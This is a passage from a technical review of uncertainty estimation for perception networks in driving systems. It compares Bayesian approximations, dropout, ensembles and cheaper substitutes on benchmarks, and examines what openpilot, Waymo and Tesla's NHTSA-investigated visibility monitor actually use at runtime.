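The last-layer version needs only one pass per frame. Besides each logit z, it calculates a standard deviation s that reflects the uncertainty in the last layer's weights. For a sigmoid score, a common approximation divides z by √(1 + πs²/8) before converting it to a probability. This counteracts a problem with unfamiliar images, whose scores tend to rise when they produce unusually strong features. If z = 4 and s = 2, the correction lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.92. If the features double in strength, z becomes 8 and s becomes 4. The uncorrected score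 then exceeds 0.999, while the corrected score is 0.95 and stays below about 0.96 however strong the features become.

The correction cannot repair mistakes in earlier layers. If those layers give the delivery vehicle the same features as an ordinary van, the last layer cannot distinguish the two. Gillis and Trappenberg rate the last-layer Laplace method as about as good as the plain softmax score, or worse, at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

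Variational inference and the Laplace approximation also tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Very different sets of weights can fit the same training data, but both methods usually describe only the neighbourhood of one such set.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step, the software disables a random selection of units, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this after training:

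1. Engineers train or fine-tune a network with dropout.
2. In operation, the software runs each frame through the network perhaps ten times, disabling a new random selection of units each time.
3. It averages the outputs and uses their spread as the uncertainty.

Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that dropout is a form of variational inference. In their approximate posterior, q, the weights attached to a unit either keep their learned values or are all zero.

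With object detectors, each pass produces its own list of boxes, so the software must also work out which boxes belong to the same object before it can compare them. Müller and colleagues group boxes by position and class. They also found that dropout is hard to add to a finished detector. Their models tolerated a dropout rate of only about 1% after minimal fine-tuning, but up to 20% after 20 rounds.

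A common objection is that the spread depends on a rate that engineers choose. Consider a unit that adds up inputs a₁, a₂ and so on. Dropout with rate r removes each input with probability r and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − r), which keeps the average sum unchanged. The variance of the sum is then

[r / (1 − r)] × (a₁² + a₂² + …)

The first factor is 0.053 at a dropout rate of 5% and 0.25 at 20%. The variance therefore grows almost fivefold, although the image and the learned weights are the same. More training data does not reduce this factor, although it should reduce epistemic uncertainty.

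Engineers can choose the dropout rate on held-out data or let the network learn it during training. If every variance grows by the same factor, a monitor that only ranks outputs by uncertainty is unaffected. In a deep network, however, dropout in different layers affects different outputs. For the detector YOLOv8x, Müller and colleagues obtained the best calibration with random changes in early layers and the best ranking of errors with changes in later layers. For another detector, RT-DETR, later layers were best for both. Engineers therefore have to tune the settings for each design.

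### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, trained separately from different random starting weights. At runtime, each network processes the frame, and the software averages their outputs and measures how much they differ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the method in 2017 without deriving it from Bayes' rule.

Fort and colleagues later offered an explanation for the success of ensembles, which Gillis and Trappenberg summarise. Training from different starting points leads to distinct solutions separated by regions of high loss, whereas the variants that dropout produces all stay close to one solution. An ensemble therefore samples several regions of the posterior, but only one point in each.

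Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, mainly because of benchmarks from 2019 and 2020. Rahman and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that comparisons repeatedly favoured ensembles, including one that used safety-related measures. But ensembles' advantage over other methods narrows once their members are properly calibrated, and one critical study achieved much of the same benefit with fewer resources.

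The members can also make the same error. They learn from the same images and labels, so all five might label the delivery vehicle "van, 0.99". *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that comes from the choice of training data and a part that comes from randomness in training. An ordinary ensemble, whose members share their training data, captures only the second part, but this appeared to be the larger one in the paper's experiments.

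The paper estimates the first part with the bootstrap, which draws random samples from the existing data, so no sample can contain a kind of vehicle that the original data lacked. The finding is therefore more reassuring about ordinary variation in the training data than about objects missing from it.

### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

For classification, the usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty uses the predictive entropy from the previous section, now with base-2 logarithms so that the unit is the bit. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' average prediction. The average of the members' own entropies estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting this average from the total leaves the disagreement, also called mutual information, which estimates epistemic uncertainty:

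disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Suppose four members each output the probability that a figure is a person rather than a post.

| Probabilities of "person" | Total (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
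| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average prediction in the first two rows is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit in both. In the first row, every member is uncertain about the image, as might happen with a blurred figure at dusk. In the second, each member is nearly certain but the members disagree, which suggests that the training data did not determine the correct answer.

The third row illustrates a criticism by Wimmer and colleagues, which Gillis and Trappenberg discuss. The members favour different answers, but the disagreement is only 0.12 bits because each of them is unsure. The last row could describe a correct answer or an error that all four members share.

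The uncertainty in a distance estimate can be split in a similar way. Suppose four members estimate that the delivery vehicle is 20, 22, 24 and 26 metres away, each with a learned standard deviation of 1 metre. The average of their variances is 1 square metre. The variance of their four estimates around the mean of 23 metres is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5 square metres. The total is 6 square metres, so the combined standard deviation is about 2.4 metres, compared with 1 metre for any single member.

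In practice, the two estimates are much harder to separate than the formulas imply. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied the entropy split to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For every method, images with high average entropy also tended to have high disagreement, with rank correlations from 0.78 to 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images were also rarer in the training data, but the paper estimates that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

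Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, found a related problem in networks that outline organs and tumours in medical images. In all the combinations that sampled several sets of weights, the average disagreement was less than a fifth of the average entropy, even on altered images, so total uncertainty was almost the same as aleatoric uncertainty. Multiplying the disagreement by a constant did not help. The problem was less severe with ensembles than with dropout, probably because ensemble members learn different things.

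One response is to use a separate method for each kind of uncertainty. When Mucsányi and colleagues paired a distance measure for unfamiliar inputs with an ordinary network's confidence, the rank correlation between the two fell to 0.15. Another response is to test any estimate on the task at hand, regardless of which kind of uncertainty it is said to measure. Disagreement was often not the best way to detect corrupted images in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, but it was a promising indicator of upcoming crashes in an earlier driving-simulator study that Rahman and colleagues describe.

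### Training time, memory and passes per frame

The methods spend their extra computation at different stages.

| Method | Training | Stored weights | Passes per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1× | 1× | 1 |
| Variational inference | about 2× | 2× | 1 per sample |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1×, then a curvature calculation | 1×, plus a matrix for the last layer | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1× | 1× | 1 per sample, often 10 to 20 |
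| Deep ensemble of five | 5× | 5× | 5 |

Dropout therefore takes less computation to train than an ensemble of five networks, but ten dropout passes take more computation per frame than running the ensemble. Its advantage in the vehicle is that it needs less memory, since it stores only one network.

Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, measured the delay for a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. On an A100, a powerful data-centre chip, one pass took 59 milliseconds and ten passes with dropout took 656. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.8 metres during one pass and 9 metres during ten, which matters if the planner waits for the result. Spare processors could run the passes in parallel, and if only the final layers use dropout, the software could run the earlier layers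 just once. Both options still require more computation per frame than a single pass.

### Cheaper substitutes

Several methods are designed to obtain similar information with little more computation than one network needs. In some, the ensemble members share weights. A sub-ensemble has one encoder, the large part of the network that extracts features from the image, and several separately initialised output sections. The encoder runs only once per frame, but because every output section uses the same features, the method cannot capture disagreement about the features themselves.

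BatchEnsemble shares even more, using the same weight matrix W for all members in each layer. Member i multiplies the entries of W by factors from two short lists of numbers, rᵢ and sᵢ. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate members need 4 million weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need 1,008,000. The members can process an image together in one batch.

But these members may hardly differ from one another. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and on heavily corrupted versions of its images.

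| Method | Accuracy on corrupted images | Calibration error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8% | 32.3% | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 57.8% | 25.1% | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 20.6% | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 30.8% | 0.008 |

BatchEnsemble performed much like a single network, and its members disagreed about one-twentieth as much as the deep ensemble's. The original BatchEnsemble paper reported better results with larger networks and three to five times as many rounds of training, so this comparison may understate what the method can do. Even the deep ensemble, the best method in the table, had confidence that differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

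Other methods measure distance in feature space. After training, engineers record the average features μ of each class and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. For a new image with features φ, the software calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class:

d² = (φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ)

With a single feature, this distance is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. A large distance to every class suggests an unfamiliar input. The method needs only one pass through the network, but it measures familiarity, not ambiguity, and it fails if the network maps an unfamiliar object to familiar features. To prevent this, some versions constrain training so that very different inputs get different features.

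The evidence on these distance methods conflicts. Gillis and Trappenberg rate a group of them as comparable to deep ensembles at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, citing the paper that introduced one of them, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty. That method came last when Mucsányi and colleagues tested it on corrupted ImageNet photographs. The Mahalanobis method came first, but its developers' recipe let it train on corruptions of the same strength, and it lost its lead at the next level of severity. A distance that works for one kind of unfamiliar image may therefore work poorly for another.

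Evidential networks output an amount of evidence for each class instead of a plain probability. If the evidence for class c is e_c, and there are C classes, the network calculates

α_c = e_c + 1, S = α₁ + … + α_C, p_c = α_c / S, u = C / S

Here p_c is the predicted probability and u is the uncertainty. With three classes and no evidence, each class has a probability of one third and u is 1. With evidence of 9 for each class, the probabilities are still one third, but S is 30 and u falls to 0.1. A single pass therefore appears to distinguish a lack of evidence from strong evidence split equally between classes.

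Training labels give the correct class but not how much evidence the network should output. That scale is largely set by a penalty in the training loss that discourages evidence for wrong classes. Suppose half of the blurred figures at dusk are people and half are posts. Evidence for "person" is then wrong half the time, so the network can learn to output little evidence even after training on thousands of such images. The low evidence would reflect ambiguity, not missing knowledge. For images far from the training data, nothing in the basic method trains the network to output low evidence.

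Two later variants address this problem. Prior networks also train on out-of-distribution examples, so they depend on whether those examples resemble what the system will encounter. Posterior networks estimate how common an image's features were in training. Even the basic form can be useful for other purposes. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, evidential methods were the best at predicting whether a classification was correct.

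### Small changes to the input

Test-time augmentation changes the image rather than the network, typically by flipping or rescaling it, and measures whether the output remains stable. It works with an already trained network but needs one pass for each version of the image. The changes also have to be harmless. Turning a street scene upside down, for example, may make the network uncertain about things it would normally recognise.

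Sahu, Sural and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to individual objects in *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles*. They assume that a reliable detection should stay stable when the object's colour changes. Their software alters the hue, saturation or brightness of each detected object, runs the detector again, and calculates the variance of the confidence score and of the box's position and size. The uncertainty is a weighted sum of these variances, with the score weighted 0.75 and the box 0.25.

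They tested it with YOLOv8 on 1,484 images from nuImages, a driving dataset.

| Score cut-off | Uncertainty limit | Correct boxes | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | 3,349 | 938 |
| 0.25 | 0.146 | 3,186 | 640 |
| 0.01 | None | 4,818 | 1,864 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 4,156 | 908 |

At the usual cut-off, the filter removed about a third of the false boxes and 5% of the correct ones. In the last row, a lower cut-off admits many faint detections, and the filter then removes the unstable ones. This combination found 807 more real objects than the setup in the first row, with 30 fewer false boxes.

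These gains may be overstated, because Sahu and colleagues appear to have chosen the weights and the limit on the same test images. They also did not compare the score with dropout or an ensemble as a filter. The system ran at five frames per second on an L4, a data-centre chip, using the largest version of YOLOv8. A false detection that depends on shape would pass the filter if it persisted through every change of colour.

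### Comparisons under changed conditions

Landgraf and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on segmentation with a large pretrained vision model. They combined the encoder of SAM2, a general model for outlining objects, with a new output section. They fine-tuned the combined model on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and tested it on the same kind of scenes with artificial rain and fog. The standard measure of overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 77% to 47% in rain and to 54% in fog.

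Uncertainty estimates were compared by flagging the more uncertain half of the pixels in each image and measuring what share of the wrong pixels this caught. Random flagging would catch about 50%.

| Method | Time per image | Normal | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax entropy | 59 ms | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 656 ms | 80% | 78% | 81% |
| Sub-ensemble, 10 output sections | 315 ms | 92% | 83% | 89% |
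| Test-time augmentation | 203 ms | 81% | 84% | 77% |
| Evidential network | 73 ms | 51% | 75% | 67% |

The sub-ensemble was clearly best in normal conditions and fog, though it made the segmentation itself slightly less accurate. In rain, no method improved on plain entropy by more than three percentage points, and dropout did worse than plain entropy while taking eleven times as long as a single pass. The evidential network did no better than chance in normal conditions, although such methods perform strongly on ImageNet. These figures measure only how well each method ranks the pixels. They don't measure how well it would work as a practical alarm, since a monitor that flags half of every image would be useless.

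The ranking also depends on the task. In their 2025 study of Depth Anything V2, Landgraf and colleagues applied the same test to distance estimates, counting a pixel as wrong if its estimate was off by a factor of 1.25 or more. They included the learned variance described in the previous section among the methods. The table gives the share of wrong pixels that each method flagged with the smallest encoder.

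| Dataset | Learned variance | Monte Carlo dropout | Sub-ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2, indoor scenes | 85% | 69% | 70% |
| Cityscapes, street scenes | 71% | 53% | 65% |
| HOPE, household objects | 58% | 56% | 53% |
| UseGeo, aerial images | 24% | 67% | 47% |

Learned variance did best on three of the four datasets and added no measurable delay, while dropout took ten times as long as a single pass. But on aerial images learned variance was much worse than chance, possibly because the training settings did not suit such large distances. Only HOPE deliberately changed conditions between training and testing, from synthetic to real images, and every method was close to chance on it. So the success of learned variance elsewhere does not show that it can detect what a network has failed to learn.

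For object detection, Müller and colleagues compared dropout with stochastic depth, which randomly skips whole blocks of layers. They progressively discarded the most uncertain boxes and scored each method by the accuracy of the remaining boxes, averaged over all discard levels. With YOLOv8x, dropout scored 0.67 and stochastic depth 0.78, but the two configurations used different score cut-offs, and the cut-off strongly affected the results.

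They also tested the detectors under changed conditions with COCO-O, which contains everyday objects in bad weather and in cartoons, sketches and tattoos. Detection accuracy dropped sharply. Entropy rose for every method, as it should, but only slightly, which leaves little room for an alarm threshold between familiar and unfamiliar images.

Differences in training make such rankings even less certain. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) point out that the version of a network that scores best on one measure may score poorly on another. Their software library for comparing these methods, *Torch-Uncertainty*, therefore saves the best version for each measure during training.

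The two studies of large pretrained models and the detector comparison did not test full deep ensembles. Christensen and colleagues did, and an ensemble of five ordinary networks performed best overall among 19 combinations of methods, but they trained each member from scratch on small medical images. With a model such as SAM2, members would normally start from the same pretrained encoder, because repeating the pretraining five times would take too much compute. The members would therefore lose some of the independence that makes ensembles work. Gillis and Trappenberg also cite evidence that disagreement can shrink as models grow, even among separately trained members, so the older benchmarks may overstate what an ensemble of today's largest vision models would add.

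## Which uncertainty methods run in deployed perception systems?

Benchmarks show how well a method works in a test, but not whether any vehicle on the road uses it. Manufacturers rarely publish the software in their products, and a company's research paper or patent shows only that its engineers have studied a method. For example, Zouzou and colleagues calculated margins for runway detectors, but this is not evidence that any airliner uses those margins to land. Better evidence comes from source code, release notes, technical descriptions of released products and regulators' files.

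Evidence about deployed methods exists for three driving systems. openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, learns to estimate a spread for each of its predictions. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, describes a separate check on the car's planned path but names no uncertainty method. Tesla has a monitor for poor visibility, and most of what is publicly known about it comes from a US investigation. None of the documents discussed below mentions Monte Carlo dropout or a deep ensemble running in a car.

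### Learned spreads in openpilot

The company comma.ai sells a small device that attaches to the windscreen. Its software, openpilot, can steer more than 300 car models and control the speed of many of them, but the driver has to supervise it at all times. The code that runs on the device is public, but the training software and most of the training data are private.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), a company research paper from comma.ai, describes how the networks are trained. It also reports on use of the released product. Over about two months, 500 users made some 87,000 trips with two versions of the trained system.

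openpilot uses two networks in sequence. The first extracts features from the camera images and predicts lane lines, road edges, the position of the car ahead and the path that openpilot's own car will take. The second network receives the features from the last two seconds. It predicts the same things again and adds the next action, which consists of a desired curvature for the steering and a desired acceleration.

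The training loss is a close relative of the variance loss from the section on confidence scores. It replaces the bell curve with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. For a true value y, a prediction μ and a spread b, the density is

exp(−|y−μ| / b) / (2b)

Taking the negative logarithm and dropping the constant log 2 gives the loss:

|y−μ| / b + log b

Suppose the network misjudges the distance to the car ahead by 2 metres. With b = 0.5, the loss is 4 − 0.69, or about 3.3. With b = 2, it is 1 + 0.69, or about 1.7. For a group of similar images, the average loss is lowest when b equals the group's average absolute error. The standard deviation is √2 times b.

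This loss uses the absolute error instead of the squared error. Doubling the error doubles the first term, whereas it would quadruple the same term in the bell-curve loss, so a few badly wrong labels do less damage to the training. The Laplace distribution also has heavier tails, so it gives large errors a higher probability. It puts 1.4% of cases more than three standard deviations from the prediction, compared with 0.3% for a bell curve.

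The network outputs μ and b in a single pass, which suits a device with a Snapdragon 845, a phone processor that would struggle to run five large networks on every frame. But b, like the learned variance, may stay small for anything missing from the training data.

Goff and colleagues do not test whether the spreads match the real errors, and another of their results suggests that such a test would be hard to design. A network trained only on recorded drives had the smallest average path error on other recordings, 0.361 compared with 0.394 for a network trained in a learned simulator. In a driving simulator, however, it passed only 5 of 24 lane-centring tests, while the other network passed all 24. Small steering errors had taken the car into positions absent from the recordings. Spreads that look well calibrated on recordings could fail for the same reason.

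### Five possible paths

The networks output five alternatives for the car's future path, each with its own spreads. This helps with the single-peak problem that Hoffmann and Klein described for steering.

Chen, Tang and colleagues rebuilt an older openpilot network in *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (2022) to find out how it worked. Their training procedure follows an outline that comma.ai had published, and it shows where the confidence of each path comes from.

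1. The network outputs five paths of 33 points each, with one confidence value per path.
2. The training software finds the path most similar to the one that the human driver took.
3. It corrects the points of that path and leaves the other four alone.
4. It pushes the confidence of that path towards 1 and the confidence of the others towards 0.

On the road, openpilot followed the path with the highest confidence. High confidence meant that a human would probably have chosen a similar path over the other four. It didn't measure whether the path was safe. If the network had missed a pedestrian, all five paths might have led through her, and one would still have had the highest confidence.

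A network can also choose badly between alternatives when the alternatives themselves are not at fault. openpilot once predicted several possible positions for the car ahead in the same way, and when another car cut in, the network tended to select a nonsensical one. This happened because training had put too little weight on choosing between the positions, which comma.ai corrected in version 0.8.10.

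### Which values reach the steering and the brakes?

Most of openpilot's spreads appear not to affect how the car drives. Goff and colleagues state that the predicted lane lines and road edges are used only for the display, not for steering. *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai's notes on its 2026 release, extends this to all the first network's predictions except the predicted car ahead, which a fallback uses. The second network sets the steering curvature directly. Goff and colleagues' description suggests that this curvature also has a learned spread, but they mention no use for it.

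Earlier versions used uncertainty in steering. The network predicted a path, and a separate optimiser calculated how to steer towards it. comma.ai designed the optimiser to steer more aggressively when the network was very certain, and extensive simulations confirmed that this improved the driving. But in the released software, a bug in the code that read the uncertainty kept the optimiser at its least aggressive setting for several months. The cars still drove, so it was not obvious that the uncertainty had no effect.

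comma.ai fixed the bug in version 0.8.10 and later abandoned the optimiser. According to *openpilot 0.10*, the company has removed it entirely from steering, and also from speed control in the so-called Experimental mode. The only clearly documented link between a learned spread and the steering seems to have gone with it.

In Experimental mode, the second network sets the acceleration. In the standard Chill mode, a conventional cruise control uses radar and the network's predictions to maintain the distance to the car ahead. One of these predictions is the probability that there is a car ahead, which is an ordinary confidence score.

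The 0.10 notes describe an attempt to improve that score for stopped cars. The software used to train the network to recognise the car ahead had been discarding 78% of low-speed frames, and comma.ai reduced this to 52%. Its engineers then simulated 25 approaches to a stopped car at various speeds and compared the probabilities. A score that rises too late leaves less room to brake, so this confidence value probably affects safety directly. The notes do not give the cut-off at which the cruise control starts to react.

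Spreads may also affect the controls indirectly. openpilot estimates the car's motion and orientation with a Kalman filter, which combines a forecast with new measurements and gives more weight to whichever has the smaller variance. Suppose the forecast speed is 20 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the camera network measures 21 with a standard deviation of 1. The measurement gets a weight of

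0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2

and the new estimate is 20.2. If the network wrongly reported a standard deviation of 0.25, its weight would rise to 0.8 and the estimate to 20.8. An overconfident network would thus pull the filter towards its own errors.

A 2024 snapshot of *openpilot Documentation* lists a variable called posenet_stds in this part of the code. The name suggests that the variable holds the standard deviations of the network's motion estimates. The filter's results help correct for the road's slope and a slightly off-centre steering wheel, and both corrections influence the steering.

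openpilot's hard safety limits use none of these estimates. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), a third-party summary, describes a separate microcontroller between the device and the car. It blocks steering commands that exceed fixed limits, stops all control when the driver brakes, and falls silent if openpilot's regular signal stops. These rules protect against sudden movements and crashed software, whatever the network's confidence. They would not stop a slow, smooth drift towards a parked van.

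### Predicting when the driver will step in

openpilot also predicts what a human driver would do next. The recordings from users' cars show when drivers braked, accelerated or took over the steering, so the network can learn the probability of each action without any manual labels.

Two of these predictions have a documented effect. Since version 0.8.10, openpilot has sounded its collision warning when the network predicts that a human would soon brake hard. The earlier warning used radar, which had trouble distinguishing a stopped car from a manhole cover. The new one can also react to things radar would miss, such as a deer. Later, comma.ai added a function that holds back acceleration in Chill mode when the network predicts that a human would not press the accelerator, for instance when the car approaches a traffic light.

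The methods in the two previous sections estimate how far an individual prediction might be off, whereas a prediction of hard braking concerns the whole situation. The predicted likelihood of braking could in principle rise for a pedestrian whom the network has not otherwise recognised, if drivers braked in similar scenes in the training data. However, drivers also take over for harmless reasons, such as wanting to change lanes, and they do not react to hazards they fail to see.

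Predicted takeovers are also well suited to a confidence display. In 2024, a volunteer built one with three bars, for steering, accelerator and brake, that changed colour when the predicted probability of a takeover passed fixed thresholds. On one drive, the brake bar turned red at a red light that the cruise control was not responding to. On a motorway, however, openpilot kept accelerating when traffic ahead might have been about to stop, and the driver had to step in without a useful warning from the bars. These are impressions from a few drives, and nobody has calculated recall or precision from them.

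comma.ai's newest device, the comma four, has an official display of this type, a "confidence ball". It probably uses the same predictions, but neither the 0.10 nor the 0.11 notes explain how the software positions the ball.

The driver-monitoring camera also relies on probabilities. For a 2026 version, comma.ai used a large vision-language model to estimate the probability that the driver in each training image was using a phone. It then trained the small network on those probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, so an ambiguous image could have an intermediate label. comma.ai tested the network on 1,000 images of drivers and on 80 difficult ones in which a phone was mounted on the dashboard but not in use. Eliminating false alarms on the mounted phones required a threshold that missed about half of the drivers who were using a phone.

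### Waymo's check on the planned path

Waymo's taxis have no driver to take over, so the software has to deal with its own errors. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes the main steps.

1. One network combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and internal features.
2. A slower vision-language model adds hints about rare situations, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear.
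3. A further network predicts what other road users will do and proposes a trajectory for the taxi.
4. A separate validation layer verifies the trajectory.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) adds some detail about the validation layer, which is itself based on AI. The layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo does not say whether the taxi then stops, slows down or chooses another path.

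The validation layer needs information about the scene to judge a path, and a network that turned pixels directly into steering commands would provide very little. Waymo's model also outputs explicit objects, their properties and the road layout, and the company gives validation during the drive as one reason for this design. From these outputs, a program can calculate, for instance, whether the planned path would pass too close to a cyclist's predicted position.

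This is a runtime monitor in the sense used here, but it examines the plan, not the network's confidence. It could reject a dangerous path even if every confidence score were high. It could catch a path through a pedestrian whom the main system had missed only if it had a source of information other than that system's list of objects.

Waymo's two accounts do not make clear how independent its validation layer is. In August, Waymo called the layer independent. In December, it listed signals for validating trajectories among the outputs of the same model that generates them, and added that the software in the car mirrors this model's structure. Even if validation runs as a separate program, it may therefore depend on the same perception. The three types of sensor provide some independence at an earlier stage, since radar can detect objects through fog or dust that blocks a camera's view, but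 Waymo does not describe an alarm for when the sensors disagree.

The validation layer is also separate from Waymo's Critic, which analyses driving logs for poor behaviour so that engineers can improve the software. This can prevent similar errors later, but the Critic does not intervene in the drive it analyses.

Waymo reports that its cars have more than ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. That figure covers the whole system, including its sensors, maps and training. In these two texts, Waymo does not report how often the validation layer intervenes, how often it is right or how many dangerous paths it lets through, and it does not name a method of uncertainty estimation. Waymo may well use several, but the texts are not evidence for any particular one.

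### Tesla's detection of poor visibility

The visibility monitor in Tesla's FSD has a narrower task than Waymo's validation layer. FSD uses only cameras, so no other type of sensor can compensate when glare, fog or dust degrades their view. NHTSA has been investigating this monitor since 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility.

One of the crashes, on 28 November 2023, was fatal. Tesla submitted its report on that crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. By March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

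The first phase of the investigation, PE24031, ended on 18 March 2026 with nine recorded crashes, which had caused one death and one reported injury. Alerts came immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla's replies also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The perception network and its monitor had therefore failed together in the conditions Tesla had built the monitor for.

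Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, not that it would have prevented them, and did not expect it to matter in the other six. There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The estimated number of cars rose from 2.4 million to 3.2 million because the new phase includes later models. NHTSA also widened its concern to the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated" and added six recent incidents that might be related.

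In a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked for the information needed to evaluate any runtime monitor. Besides the detection and alert times, it asked how many visibility alerts the car gave before each crash, how long before the crash the last one came, and how fast the car was travelling at impact. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise.

At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres per second. If the monitor took two seconds to detect a bank of fog and the driver took two more to react, the car would travel about 110 metres before the driver braked.

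In the letter, NHTSA names two components of the monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it requests the size of the training data, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, the classification cut-off, and the counts of true and false positives and negatives. It also asks for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert. These requests suggest that Tesla trained a classifier on labelled examples and raises an alert when the classifier's score passes a threshold.

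That is inferred from a regulator's questions rather than from a description by Tesla. The score could come from an ordinary softmax or sigmoid output, from several networks or from something else. A score for "this image is degraded" also would not measure an object detector's uncertainty, since a detector may still work well in fog.

NHTSA also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether these changes made the system miss more real cases. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The regulator asks for any studies of how this affected drivers' ability to notice the alert, since a timely detection does not help if the driver misses the alert.

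In April 2025, Tesla also announced "direct photon counting", a way of processing camera data that it said eliminates degradation from glare. This would improve the image rather than warn that it is poor. NHTSA asks which cars have it and whether it would have helped in each crash. It also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

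Finally, the letter lists fifteen public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they are accurate. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its difficulties with fog, rain and direct sunlight. When visibility is poor, the fallback is a human driver, and drivers who believe such statements may be less ready to take over.

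Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and NHTSA can fine the company up to $27,874 per day for a late or incomplete reply. NHTSA asked Tesla to state for each modification whether it intends to file a recall.

### What the standards ask for

Three documents set out much of what regulators and customers expect from automotive and aviation developers. They focus mainly on what a developer has to demonstrate and largely leave the choice of technique to the developer.

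ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken. A typical case is a camera network that works as designed but does not recognise a pedestrian in low sun. Developers have to search for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Once the cars are on the road, they also have to keep watching for new problems, mainly by collecting and evaluating field experience rather than by raising alarms during a drive.

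ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the requirements, training data, testing and operation of AI components in road vehicles. It calls for an argument, backed by evidence, that the component is safe enough. If that argument relies on a runtime monitor, the developer also needs evidence that the monitor works.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on machine learning, whose second edition was published in 2024, comes closest to calling for a runtime monitor. Applicants must define the conditions in which a system may operate, such as ranges of light and weather, and provide a way to monitor whether its inputs stay within them. The guidance also calls for explanations suited to the people who need them, such as engineers, investigators or pilots.

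None of the three documents prescribes a particular uncertainty method, such as Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles or conformal prediction, and none requires saliency maps. A developer could offer a saliency map as an explanation under EASA's guidance, but would have to justify why it is suitable. We therefore can't infer which method a product uses from its compliance with these documents.

### The evidence by system

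| System | Documented method | Use at runtime | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot, scene and path | Learned Laplace spreads; five paths, with confidence values documented for older versions | Mainly display; choice of path in older versions | Strong for the training method; no documented effect of the spreads on current steering |
| openpilot, car ahead | Probability that a car is present | Cruise control in Chill mode | Strong for the output; its exact role is inferred |
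| openpilot, driver's next action | Predicted probability of braking or accelerating | Collision warning; holding back acceleration | Strong for the use; little evidence on accuracy |
| Waymo | No uncertainty method named; separate AI-based check of each trajectory | Backstop against unsafe paths | Company's own description, without results for the check |
| Tesla FSD | Detection of degraded camera views; probably a trained classifier with a threshold | Alert to the driver | Strong for its existence and failures, from the regulator's files; method undisclosed |

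## How does an uncertainty score become an alarm and a safe reaction?

A network that labels every pixel can output a million uncertainty values per frame, and a camera may supply 20 frames a second. A runtime monitor has to reduce this stream to a single decision about whether to react or carry on. Aravantinos and Schlicht point out in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that safety engineers treat a fault as either present or absent, so a continuous score is only a tool for detecting a fault.

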